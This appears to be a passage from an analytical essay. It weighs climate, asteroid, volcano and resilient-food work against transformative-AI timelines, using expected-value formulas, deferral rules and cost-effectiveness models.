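Σ *b*(*t*) · [(1 − *F*(*t*)) + *k* · *F*(*t*)].

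A *k* of zero means AI removes the benefit entirely, either by solving the problem or by killing the people who would have gained, while a *k* of one means AI makes no difference to the benefit. If ten units of benefit are due in 2050, the chance that AI has arrived by then is 75%, and *k* is 10%, the expected benefit is 10 × (0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 3.25 units.

The table applies the formula to two invented projects, each worth 100 units of good without transformative AI. The adaptation project pays for cooling centres and flood warnings, and produces five units a year from 2028 to 2047. The emissions project produces one unit a year from 2036 to 2045 and 2.25 units a year from 2046 to 2085, so 90% of its benefits come after 2045.

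The early timeline gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every five years after that. The late timeline has a median of 2038, the date Toby Ord gave in an interview with Wiblin, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every 12 years after that. Both leave some chance of a much later arrival. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning with such a wide range because there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date.

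| Project | Early timeline, *k* = 10% | Early timeline, *k* = 50% | Late timeline, *k* = 10% | Late timeline, *k* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 12 | 51 | 24 | 58 |
| Adaptation | 35 | 64 | 59 | 77 |

The adaptation project is worth more than the emissions project in every column, but how much more depends mainly on *k*. When *k* is 10%, it is worth 2.4 times as much on the late timeline and 2.8 times as much on the early one. When *k* is 50%, it is worth only 1.3 times as much on the late timeline and 1.2 times as much on the early one.

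Which project a donor should fund can depend on *k*. Suppose she thinks the emissions project would do twice as much good per dollar as the adaptation project if AI never came. She should then choose adaptation if *k* is 10% and emissions if *k* is 50%. Moving the median by seven years changes how much good her money does, but her choice in each case is the same on both timelines.

### Denkenberger and Ackva on adaptation

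Johannes Ackva leads climate research at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, suggested to him that donors who expect AGI soon have reason to favour resilience over emissions cuts. Denkenberger's example was extreme weather in several places at once, which could happen within ten years, before emissions cuts could prevent it.

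Ackva disagreed on two points. He thought that donors who come to expect AGI sooner should mainly move money into reducing AI risk, not rearrange their climate grants. This is an argument that work on AI risk outweighs climate work. Within climate work, he accepted only a mild shift towards faster projects. He said that if there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2032, climate work whose benefits start only in 2032 loses some of its value, but not dramatically.

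That example understates the effect on emissions work, because the value of a benefit due in 2050 depends on the chance of AGI by 2050. If a 10% chance by 2032 reflects a constant annual chance from now on, the chance by 2050 is about 34%. The benefit then loses a moderate share of its value, 31% if *k* is 10% and 17% if *k* is 50%. On the early timeline above, the chance by 2050 is 96%, and the losses are 87% and 48%. So Ackva's conclusion fits his forecast, but someone who expects AI in five years can't simply adopt it.

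His second point was that sudden climate catastrophes are unlikely, which lowers the expected value of preparing for them. Founders Pledge tries to minimise expected damage, so it could in principle fund resilience. Ackva supported Denkenberger's work on feeding people after disasters, but thought nuclear winter was a better reason for it than climate change.

A separate argument for adaptation has nothing to do with AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career in climate work, describes how campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. The essay says adaptation is still underfunded. If so, the next dollar may achieve more there than in emissions work, which has had far more attention.

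The choice is also less stark than the two invented projects suggest, because some emissions cuts bring benefits soon. Closing a coal plant reduces warming in 2060, but it also reduces the soot that people breathe next year. Most of the benefit from cleaner air would come before transformative AI, even on the early timeline.

### Tipping points and AI forecasts

*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* starts from the possibility that dangers from AI will arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. It examines how climate researchers should prepare for three broad scenarios of AI development, rather than recommending a single response. It considers changes to how researchers communicate and what graduate students learn, and whether climate specialists should work with AI safety researchers.

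Its author has also compared forecasts of AGI with the dates of climate tipping points, which are levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing largely by itself. The AGI forecast, from the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of 2033, with a quarter of the probability before 2028 and a quarter after 2045. To meet the question's demanding standard, a system has to pass a two-hour test in which a judge tries to tell it from a human, and assemble a model car using robotic limbs. By July 2026 the median had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032.

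The climate dates in the comparison were deliberately the earliest in the literature. The comparison put the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water towards Europe, as early as 2037 to 2055, and marked those dates as especially speculative. The IPCC, by contrast, concluded in 2021 with medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Some later statistical studies put a collapse around the middle of the century, so the date remains in dispute.

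The speed of the damage is a little less uncertain. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated how much warming would trigger each tipping point and how long the resulting change would take.

| Part of the climate system | Warming that triggers the change | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|
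| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2°C) | About 10 years |
| Ocean mixing south of Greenland | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8°C) | 10 years (5–50) |
| AMOC | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6°C) | 100 years (50–200) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |

These estimates mostly support Ackva. Even if the AMOC began to collapse in 2037, the worst effects would probably come decades later, after the median date for AGI. The clearest exception is ocean mixing south of Greenland, which could fail within about ten years and cool parts of the North Atlantic region. The cooling would disrupt European farming and energy supplies, but nobody expects it to destroy civilisation. Coral reefs are already in severe decline, and losing them would badly harm people who depend on them for food and protection from storms.

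Work to prevent late damage can't always wait. Warming in the 2030s could commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to melting over many centuries. If AI could not reverse this, an emissions cut made today would still be valuable after AI arrived, and *k* for that part of the benefit would be close to one. But people would have centuries to move cities or find a way to refreeze the ice, probably with much better technology than ours.

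The preprint's author worries most about a different danger, "termination shock". A government could cool the planet cheaply by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If it did this for thirty years while emissions continued, and a war then stopped the spraying, the decades of warming that the particles had masked would appear within a few years. Stopping after two years would do much less harm. Termination shock is therefore not a serious danger over five years, but it would be over 50, and the AI transition could cause a war that interrupts the spraying.

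### Whether AI would solve climate change

The case for a low *k* is that advanced AI would make clean energy, batteries and carbon removal much cheaper. This is plausible, and it would help most in industries such as steel, cement and aviation, where clean alternatives are still poor or expensive. But much of the technology for clean electricity already exists. Nuclear power has been mature for decades. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. *Notes from the other existential risk* credits this with helping to rule out some of the worst warming scenarios.

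Permits, grid connections and opposition from voters or fossil-fuel producers often hold up clean electricity. AI could design a better reactor, but a town might still refuse to have it nearby. Even technology that everybody wants would take time to replace power stations and steelworks, which last for decades, so *k* would probably be close to one in the first years after transformative AI arrives and fall later.

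AI could also make climate politics harder. Felippa Amanta and Charlie Wilson of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute have mapped dozens of possible links between AI risks and climate goals. As described in Tech Policy Press, the risks include misinformation and malicious use, and could affect climate policy, the institutions that run it and the spread of low-carbon technology. The map doesn't show how strong any of these links is.

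The bigger worry is growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In one case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it amounts to a new industrial revolution, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. In that case, income per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI.

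In both cases AI increases emissions, because data centres use energy and a larger economy consumes more. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it resembles earlier information technology. If it resembles an industrial revolution, it adds 0.8°C, bringing total warming to 4.2°C. The model also estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

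| Social cost of carbon with weak climate policy | Tonne emitted in 2050 | Tonne emitted in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional AI | $166 | $492 |
| AI like earlier information technology | $126 | $376 |
| AI like an industrial revolution | $425 | $4,107 |

Dividing these figures gives a rough idea of *k* for emissions work. In the modest case, a tonne avoided in 2050 is worth only about 76% as much as it would be without AI, mainly because AI helps people adapt to the warming. In the industrial-revolution case, it is worth 2.6 times as much. When *k* is above one, AI makes emissions work more valuable, so a shorter timeline would favour it.

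Transformative AI would then also strengthen the case for cutting emissions over adapting, contrary to Denkenberger's advice. Ye and colleagues found that, with weak policy, the warming caused by industrial-revolution AI would be equivalent to permanently losing 25.7% of consumption. AI-assisted adaptation reduced the loss only to 23.2%, while an optimal carbon tax by itself reduced it to 2.5%. Even without the tax, AI left people richer overall, because the climate costs cancelled only about a quarter of its economic gains.

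This value of *k* is probably too high. The model assumes that AI applications cut global emissions by three billion tonnes in 2035, which allows for useful improvements but not for a technology that replaces fossil fuels everywhere. Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the economy by around 90% to cancel the extra emissions in the industrial-revolution case. They call this unrealistic, but people who expect superintelligence expect discoveries with effects about that large. The weak-policy case also leads to about 3.4°C of warming without AI, well above the 2.2–2.6°C expected on current trends. Finally, the figures are in dollars, and losing a dollar matters less to people who are several times richer.

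A donor can average *k* across these possibilities, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, so *k* is zero; a 40% chance that it mostly solves climate change, so *k* is 10%; and a 40% chance that it leaves climate damage roughly as it would have been, so *k* is one. The average is 44%. If growth instead doubled the value of emissions cuts in the last case, the average would be 84%. These weights are only illustrative, but they show that an average *k* of 10% is hard to defend, because it requires near certainty that AI will either solve climate change or cause a catastrophe.

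Denkenberger raised another danger that work on emissions wouldn't address. If AI made industry grow extremely fast, the heat from using energy could warm the planet directly, especially if the energy came from nuclear reactors or from solar panels in space. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That increase would take more than a century at 4% growth a year, but less than 18 years at 30%. Whoever governed the AI economy would have to control this heat, so the danger is a weak reason to fund climate projects now.

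### Climate stress as a danger to AI governance

Climate work could also matter to the long-term future by making the AI transition safer. Some people who work on both problems argue that warming will cause shortages, migration and political extremism, and that unstable governments will build more autonomous weapons and find it harder to agree on limits for AI. If crops failed repeatedly or an insurance market collapsed while states were racing to build the best AI systems, the diplomats and ministers responsible for AI would have less time for it.

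One critic pointed out that the weapons version of this argument depends on three claims: climate change increases instability, instability leads to more autonomous weapons, and those weapons raise existential risk. Someone who is 70% confident in each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 34% confident that all three are true. That figure covers only the direction of each effect, so the combined effect could still be tiny even if all three claims are true.

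The first link has the most evidence, but experts still disagree about it. Chris Blattman, an economist who studies war, is sceptical because, as in Fearon's theory, scarcity doesn't remove the reasons to make a deal. He finds the evidence on temperature somewhat stronger than the evidence on water, but is puzzled about why temperature would affect conflict. Defenders of the link cite a 2015 review by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, which found that conflict tends to rise with temperature. They add that a shortage could break a fragile peace even if leaders don't become less rational.

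The link from instability to weapons is weaker. The United States has flown Predator drones since 1995, through several changes in the level of extremism, because they are effective. Military budgets and the technology's usefulness probably explain more about autonomous weapons than climate does. The argument's defenders reply that climate stress affects many connected institutions at once, so a single causal chain is the wrong model. That is reasonable, but an effect spread across many institutions is even harder to measure.

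Even a small effect could matter to a longtermist. Suppose climate stress adds half a percentage point to the 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. In the model from the nuclear case, removing a tenth of that stress would be worth about 500 units. That is more than the value of removing a tenth of the nuclear risk at Ord's 2% chance of permanent ruin, but far less than the value of removing a tenth of the AI risk. Nobody has estimated the actual size of this effect, and it could be close to zero.

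Even if the effect is real, emissions cuts would do little about it on short timelines, because they barely change temperatures over the next 15 years. Drought planning, food reserves and mediation between neighbouring states could reduce the stress in time. The critic of the weapons argument thought several people should work on political stability, and at least one of them should think about climate.

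## Asteroids and volcanic eruptions: whether research can wait for AI

Large asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions are so rare that delaying preparation by five years adds very little danger. Progress in AI doesn't make them more likely either, though it may make nuclear wars and engineered pandemics more likely. If any work on existential risk can wait for AI, work on asteroids and eruptions should be able to. But only part of that work is analysis, which AI may soon do cheaply. The rest involves building telescopes and watching the sky.

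### How often they happen

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near the Earth, estimates that one over 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region, hits about every 20,000 years on average. Asteroids over a kilometre wide, which could harm the whole world, hit about every 640,000 years. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million asteroids for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the likely number of real asteroids over 140 metres wide, that is one impact every 11,000 years. This estimate is rough, because one more or one fewer simulated hit would have made it about 8,000 or 17,000 years.

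The rate of very large eruptions is much less certain. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates of one every 17,000 years and one every 1.1 million years for eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Flood basalts, lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, probably contributed to several mass extinctions but begin only once every 20 to 30 million years. The table converts these intervals into probabilities with the formula used for nuclear war.

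| Event | Average interval | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 metres | 11,000 to 20,000 years | 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 220 to 1 in 400 |
| Asteroid over 1 kilometre | 640,000 years | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Eruption over 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 340 to 1 in 22,000 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 4 million to 1 in 6 million | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 600,000 |

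At Aldred's hazard, by comparison, the chance of a nuclear war in five years is 1 in 40.

Few of these events would cause extinction. According to a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, as researchers once thought, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could do it.

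### What humanity's survival shows

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including undiscovered ones. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 throughout, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. If it had been 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten, so the true figure is probably lower than that. The same reasoning applied to the genus *Homo*, which has lasted about two million years, gives a probable limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

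One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If science takes a very long time to develop, every scientist will look back on a long history, even on a dangerous planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the few species that did develop science on a dangerous planet would usually have done so early, before something killed them, so their scientists would see a short history. In their simplest model, allowing for survivorship less than doubles the limits. The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years, but that is hard to believe because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere.

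The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. Unlike early humans, we depend on power grids and on grain from other continents. A government might also mistake a small asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack, which would be more dangerous if the race to build AI had already brought two nuclear powers close to war. On the other hand, there are now far more people, spread across far more places, which should make extinction less likely.

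For a longtermist, even the upper limit on the value of reducing natural extinction risk is very low. In the model from the nuclear case, removing a tenth of all natural extinction risk for five years is worth at most about half a unit if the annual risk is 1 in 870,000, and at most 29 units if it is 1 in 14,000. Removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth about 20,000 units.

### How many asteroids astronomers have found

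Astronomers have dealt with most of the danger from the largest asteroids by finding them. They track about 95% of those over a kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. If the remaining 5% hit as often as *NEOMOD 3* implies, the chance of an impact this century is about 1 in 130,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite almost the same figure, 1 in 120,000, from Ord's *The Precipice*.

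Smaller asteroids are harder to see. The US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres wide by 2020, but in the studies that Nugent and colleagues compare, estimates of the share found range from 38% to 55%. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) gives a figure of only about 30% for those 100 to 300 metres wide.

Two new telescopes should find many of the asteroids that astronomers haven't yet discovered. AURA, a group of universities that manages observatories, expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to raise the known share of asteroids over 140 metres from around 40% to around 70%. NASA's NEO Surveyor will look for the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones and those close to the Sun in the sky. In simulations, it finds about 90% of asteroids over 140 metres, according to Exame's *A nova missão da Nasa* (2025).

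Early discovery matters because deflection is slow. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into an asteroid about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres a second. By itself, a change that small moves an asteroid only about 80 kilometres off course in a year, while the Earth's radius is almost 6,400 kilometres. Nugent and colleagues think a similar mission could prevent an impact with years to decades of warning.

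### The deferral rule

Suppose a project costs *C* today, and AI will later save a fraction *s* of that cost. Once finished, the project lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by Δ, and the catastrophe would destroy something worth *V*. Waiting *w* years saves *s·C* but gives up *w* years of protection, so it makes sense to wait if

*s·C* > Δ · *w* · *V*.

Natural hazards favour waiting because Δ can't be larger than the hazard itself, which is tiny.

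The value of *s* depends on what AI can do. Most of the 2026 evidence that *s* might be large, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, comes from research on AI itself, where experiments run on a computer. Naam's findings also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work. If the forecasters are right, 90% is therefore a plausible guess for a study done mostly by computer simulation. For a telescope, 10% seems more reasonable, because most of the money goes on hardware, testing and launch.

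If AI can do a $10 million study of how volcanic plumes spread for a tenth of the price five years from now, waiting saves $9 million. This example assumes that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that better plume forecasts would reduce that harm slightly. The table shows how much protection is lost by waiting five years.

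| Average interval between eruptions | The study reduces the harm by 0.01% | The study reduces the harm by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 years | $2.9 million | $29 million |
| 1.1 million years | $0.05 million | $0.5 million |

Waiting is better in three of the four cases, and worse only if these eruptions are fairly frequent and the study is quite useful.

Even that case may favour waiting, because human researchers also need time. If people would take four years to finish the study and AI could do it in weeks, waiting five years delays the results by only about one year. The loss falls from $29 million to $5.9 million, which is less than the $9 million saved. In general, the number of years of protection lost is *w*, plus the years the project will take with AI, minus the years it would take now.

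Suppose a telescope costs $1 billion, takes seven years to build, and would raise the share of asteroids over 140 metres that astronomers have found from 70% to 90%. If these asteroids hit once every 20,000 years and people could deflect every one they found in time, the telescope would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an impact each year. If the average impact would do $5 trillion of harm, with the few largest impacts accounting for most of that average, this protection would be worth $50 million a year. Waiting five years would give up $250 million of protection to save $100 million, so it is better to start now.

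A donor who invested the billion dollars at 3% a year would earn another $159 million while she waited, which makes waiting and spending now almost equally good. But this return is a reason to delay any project with modest annual benefits, whether or not AI is coming.

AI could change the answer by speeding up construction. If it cut the time from seven years to four, waiting would delay the telescope by two years, and the $100 million of lost protection would equal the saving. If it cut the time to one year, a telescope begun in five years would be ready before one begun today. A one-year build seems optimistic for the first years after AI arrives, since parts would still need testing and the telescope would still need a rocket. Money and politics also cause much of the delay. According to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, Congress told NASA in 2005 to track these asteroids, and NASA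 plans to launch NEO Surveyor in September 2027 for a survey of at least five years.

The rule applies only to unspent money. Engineers have already built much of NEO Surveyor, and its sunshade reached the main contractor ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. Cheaper engineering in 2031 can't recover the money already spent, so postponing the launch would save very little and give up years of protection.

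For a longtermist, *V* is so large that the rule in this form would never allow delay, so she has to compare the protection lost by waiting with what the saved money could do elsewhere. Natural extinction risk has an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, so waiting five years to remove a tenth of it gives up at most about half a unit. Spending the saved money on AI risk would do more good if it removed 0.0003% of that risk.

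### What should come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asks which kinds of work people should do first when a danger is decades away. His main reason for waiting is that the further away something is, the harder it is to see what will help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that a different approach mattered more, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. For this reason, Ord thought specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

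He gives four reasons for doing some work early:

- **Course setting** is finding out whether the current plan is wrong. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement** includes training and better-run organisations, which pay off for longer if they come first.
- **Growth** means using labour or money now to have more of it later, by investing or by recruiting people.
- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

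Ord was least sure about serial depth, but it matters a lot for asteroids. Astronomers need telescopes to find and track an asteroid before engineers can design a mission, and the spacecraft then has to reach the asteroid years before the impact date. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait here than it is for AI, because astronomers know what they are looking for. Nugent and colleagues infer from decades of consistent results that the undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits much like the known ones.

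Course setting is a good reason to do some volcano research now. The two estimates of how often very large eruptions happen differ by a factor of 65, and in the plume example, whether to wait can depend on which estimate is used. A modest study that narrowed the gap would improve later decisions about eruptions, including how much to spend on feeding people after one.

Investment growth is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, when Ord was writing and surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. Money invested at 3% a year more than doubles over 30 years but grows by only 16% over five.

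After writing the essay, Ord added a point from Cotton-Barratt that favours early work. If a disaster comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so each extra year of work makes more difference. This applies to eruptions, since the next one is as likely in 2028 as in any other year.

### Which projects AI could finish

Ord's essay is about when people should work, whereas Rethink Priorities offers a test of whether AI could do the work for them. The test starts with the number of separate technical, economic, political or legal, and cultural steps that success requires. The more steps there are, and the more independent they are, the less likely AI is to complete them all. If AI has a 90% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it has a 66% chance of completing the project. If its chance at one of them is only 30%, the total falls to 22%.

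The next question in the test is whether AI can do these steps well. Rethink Priorities is most confident about invention, fairly confident about cutting costs, and much less confident about political and cultural change. Another question is whether AI will also help the other side. Meat companies, for example, can use AI to make factory farming more profitable, but no lobby will use it to make malaria more resistant to drugs. The table applies the test to natural hazards and, for comparison, nuclear arsenals. Its entries are rough judgements.

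| Project | Technical and economic steps | Political and cultural steps | Does AI help an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling volcanic plumes | Mostly cheap analysis | Few | No |
| Finding asteroids | Software, but also expensive telescopes | Steady public funding | No |
| Deflecting an asteroid | Spacecraft and launches | Agreement between governments | Only if governments distrust each other |
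| Cutting nuclear arsenals | Inspection technology | Agreement between armed rivals | Yes |

Work on asteroids and volcanoes compares well with work on other risks mainly because these hazards don't react to it. A better telescope doesn't change an asteroid's orbit, whereas a better missile-tracking system may lead a rival to build more missiles.

Deflecting an asteroid is a political problem as well as a technical one. A push moves the asteroid's predicted impact point across the Earth's surface, and if the push is too weak to make it miss, the asteroid could hit a country that was originally safe. Even if AI calculates the path, it can't make that country's government accept the risk.

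### Objections to waiting

The deferral rule doesn't account for the skills people lose when a field stops hiring. This can happen quickly. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *NASA* (2026). Of its 36 major projects, 25 have reported effects from the losses. NASA announced in February 2026 that it would start hiring again, but the president then proposed cutting its budget by more than 20%, so it may not be able to.

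The damage to schedules has been small so far. Only two of the 18 projects that NASA is designing in detail or building reported delays in the past year, totaling two months. The loss of specialists may do more harm to projects that haven't started. If AI can soon replace them, their departure will matter less, so this objection is strongest if AI comes late. Guarding against the loss is also fairly cheap. A funder who postponed the plume study could pay two volcanologists $200,000 a year each to stay in the field. Over five years, that would cost $2 million and leave $7 million of the saving.

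A more serious problem is that reasoning can't reveal an asteroid nobody has observed. The Rubin Observatory found more than 11,000 new asteroids in about a million observations over a month and a half. The University of Washington (2026), where researchers wrote much of the software, credits a large mirror and the world's most powerful astronomical camera as well as the new software. AI might have written the software faster, but without the telescope it would have had no observations to analyze. Other measurements take much longer. SpaceWar's *Small Near-Earth Asteroids Show Distinct Composition From Larger Objects, Study Finds* reports that astronomers used three large telescopes between 2014 and 2025 to study the composition of 189 near-Earth asteroids. They need this information to predict how an asteroid would behave in the atmosphere.

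Some data can be collected only once. Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, will pass safely but very close to the Earth in 2029, and the European Space Agency is preparing a mission to meet it, according to Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів*. An AI built in 2031 could analyse measurements from the flyby but couldn't recover any that weren't made at the time. Better AI would probably make such data more valuable, since it could learn more from them.

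Once AI can do excellent research, companies will probably use it to improve AI, develop drugs and design weapons before anyone uses it to study volcanoes. If that added three years to the wait, postponing the plume study would mean losing eight years of protection instead of five. The extra delay matters little for a study that needs a few weeks of computing, because a foundation could pay for the computing. It is a bigger problem for telescopes and spacecraft, which would compete with the rest of a booming economy for factories and rockets.

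Nobody knows when AI will be good enough. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning a portfolio of work around this uncertainty. In the plume example, if AI has only a 50% chance of being ready in five years, the expected saving from waiting falls from $9 million to $4.5 million. With eruptions every 17,000 years and a 0.01% reduction in harm, waiting still makes sense, because it gives up only $2.9 million. It stops making sense if the chance of AI being ready by then is below about a third.

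A funder who waits for AI also risks waiting forever. If AI still seems five years away in 2031, the same argument will support another delay, and three such delays would give up 15 years of protection for a single saving. She can prevent this by deciding now in what year she will pay people to do the study if AI still can't.

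## Resilient foods compared with AI safety research

Volcano research may be able to wait for AI, but people would need food after an eruption whether or not anyone had predicted it. Denkenberger's organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), works on how to feed people after such disasters. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared preparing emergency foods with funding AI safety research and concluded that food was probably the better use of the next dollar. They wrote before forecasts of transformative AI within five years became common and before donors greatly increased their spending on AI safety.

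### Food without sunlight

Resilient foods depend less on sunlight than ordinary crops. Mushrooms grow on wood, and factories can turn plant fibre into sugar. Some bacteria live on natural gas or hydrogen, and people can eat the protein they produce. Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and simple greenhouses could keep some crops alive in the tropics. Preparation means research, pilot plants, and plans for quickly converting factories, such as those that now make fish feed from bacteria.

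The worst disaster in the model is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from the war could block the sun for five to ten years. A very large eruption or asteroid could do the same, but is much less likely. The world stores about half a year's food. By one estimate, about 90% of the war's survivors would starve if sunlight were lost for five years, assuming no aid and no migration. Storing enough food for everyone would be extremely expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished.

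The model also covers smaller disasters that suddenly cut world food output by about 10%, such as extreme weather on several continents, a new crop disease, or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. People could make up the shortfall by wasting less food and feeding less grain to animals, but prices might still rise beyond what the poorest can pay.

### Two sets of guesses

The comparison uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One version takes several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. The table gives the average inputs, along with the 5th to 95th percentile range for how long preparation stays useful.

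| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | about 0.6% | about 0.5% |
| Share of the long-term future lost in that war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of this loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the long-term future lost in a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of this loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |
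| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 (5 to 50) | 75 (30 to 150) |

With the survey version's averages, preparing for nuclear war is worth 1.5% of the value of the long-term future (0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%), and preparing for smaller food shortfalls is worth another 2.3% (3% × 20 × 13% × 30%). In Sandberg's version, preparing for nuclear war is worth about 0.5%, and preparing for the smaller shortfalls adds almost nothing.

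The AI half is the same in both versions and adapts earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. In the model, the average existential risk from AI is about 5%, and 500 people are working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, at a cost of $6 million each over a career. Doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, and each new researcher eventually brings in 1.3 others. On these figures, one more researcher is worth about 0.001% of the long-term future. The 500 careers would cost $3 billion in total, which is also the amount Denkenberger and colleagues expected to be spent on AI safety.

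The model assumes spending roughly $100 million on resilient foods prevents 30% of the loss from a food disaster, while spending an extra $3 billion on AI safety prevents 3% of the loss from AI. The table shows how many times more valuable a dollar spent on resilient foods is than a dollar spent on AI safety, and the share of random draws in which resilient foods are more valuable per dollar.

| Dollar spent on food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
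|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

These percentages match the journal version. The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher ones, 86% and 99% for the survey version. All of these percentages are conditional on the model's structure being correct, and Denkenberger and colleagues warn that doubts about the structure should greatly reduce overall confidence.

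The ratios are also sensitive to how they are calculated. In the survey version, multiplying the average inputs by hand makes the average dollar spent on resilient foods more than 200 times as valuable as the dollar spent on AI safety, rather than 20 times. This is probably because a few random draws have very few AI researchers, which makes each researcher look extraordinarily productive and raises the AI average.

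### Why the next dollar looks so good

Both halves of the model assume logarithmic returns, so every doubling of a field's total spending does the same amount of good. If a field has spent *S* dollars so far, it has done *k* · ln(*S*) units of good, where *k* reflects how much is at stake and how much of the problem each doubling solves. The value of one more dollar is the derivative, *k*/*S*. If two fields have the same *k* and one has spent a thousand times as much as the other, its next dollar does a thousandth as much good.

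The published ratios give food's *k* relative to AI's. In the survey version, the next dollar spent on resilient foods is worth 400 spent on AI safety, but AI safety spending is $3 billion, 3,000 times the roughly $1 million spent on food. Food's *k* is therefore 400/3,000 of AI's, or about one-seventh. In Sandberg's version it is one-thirtieth. AI is thus the more important problem in both versions, and the next dollar is worth more when spent on food only because so much less has been spent on it.

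The comparison is also between the first million dollars spent on resilient foods and the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues defend this by arguing that committed donors will pay for the best AI projects anyway, whereas nobody else is likely to plan how to convert fish-feed factories in a disaster. That is a fair reason if the AI money is coming, but a donor who doubts it should compare the two fields at the same stage of funding.

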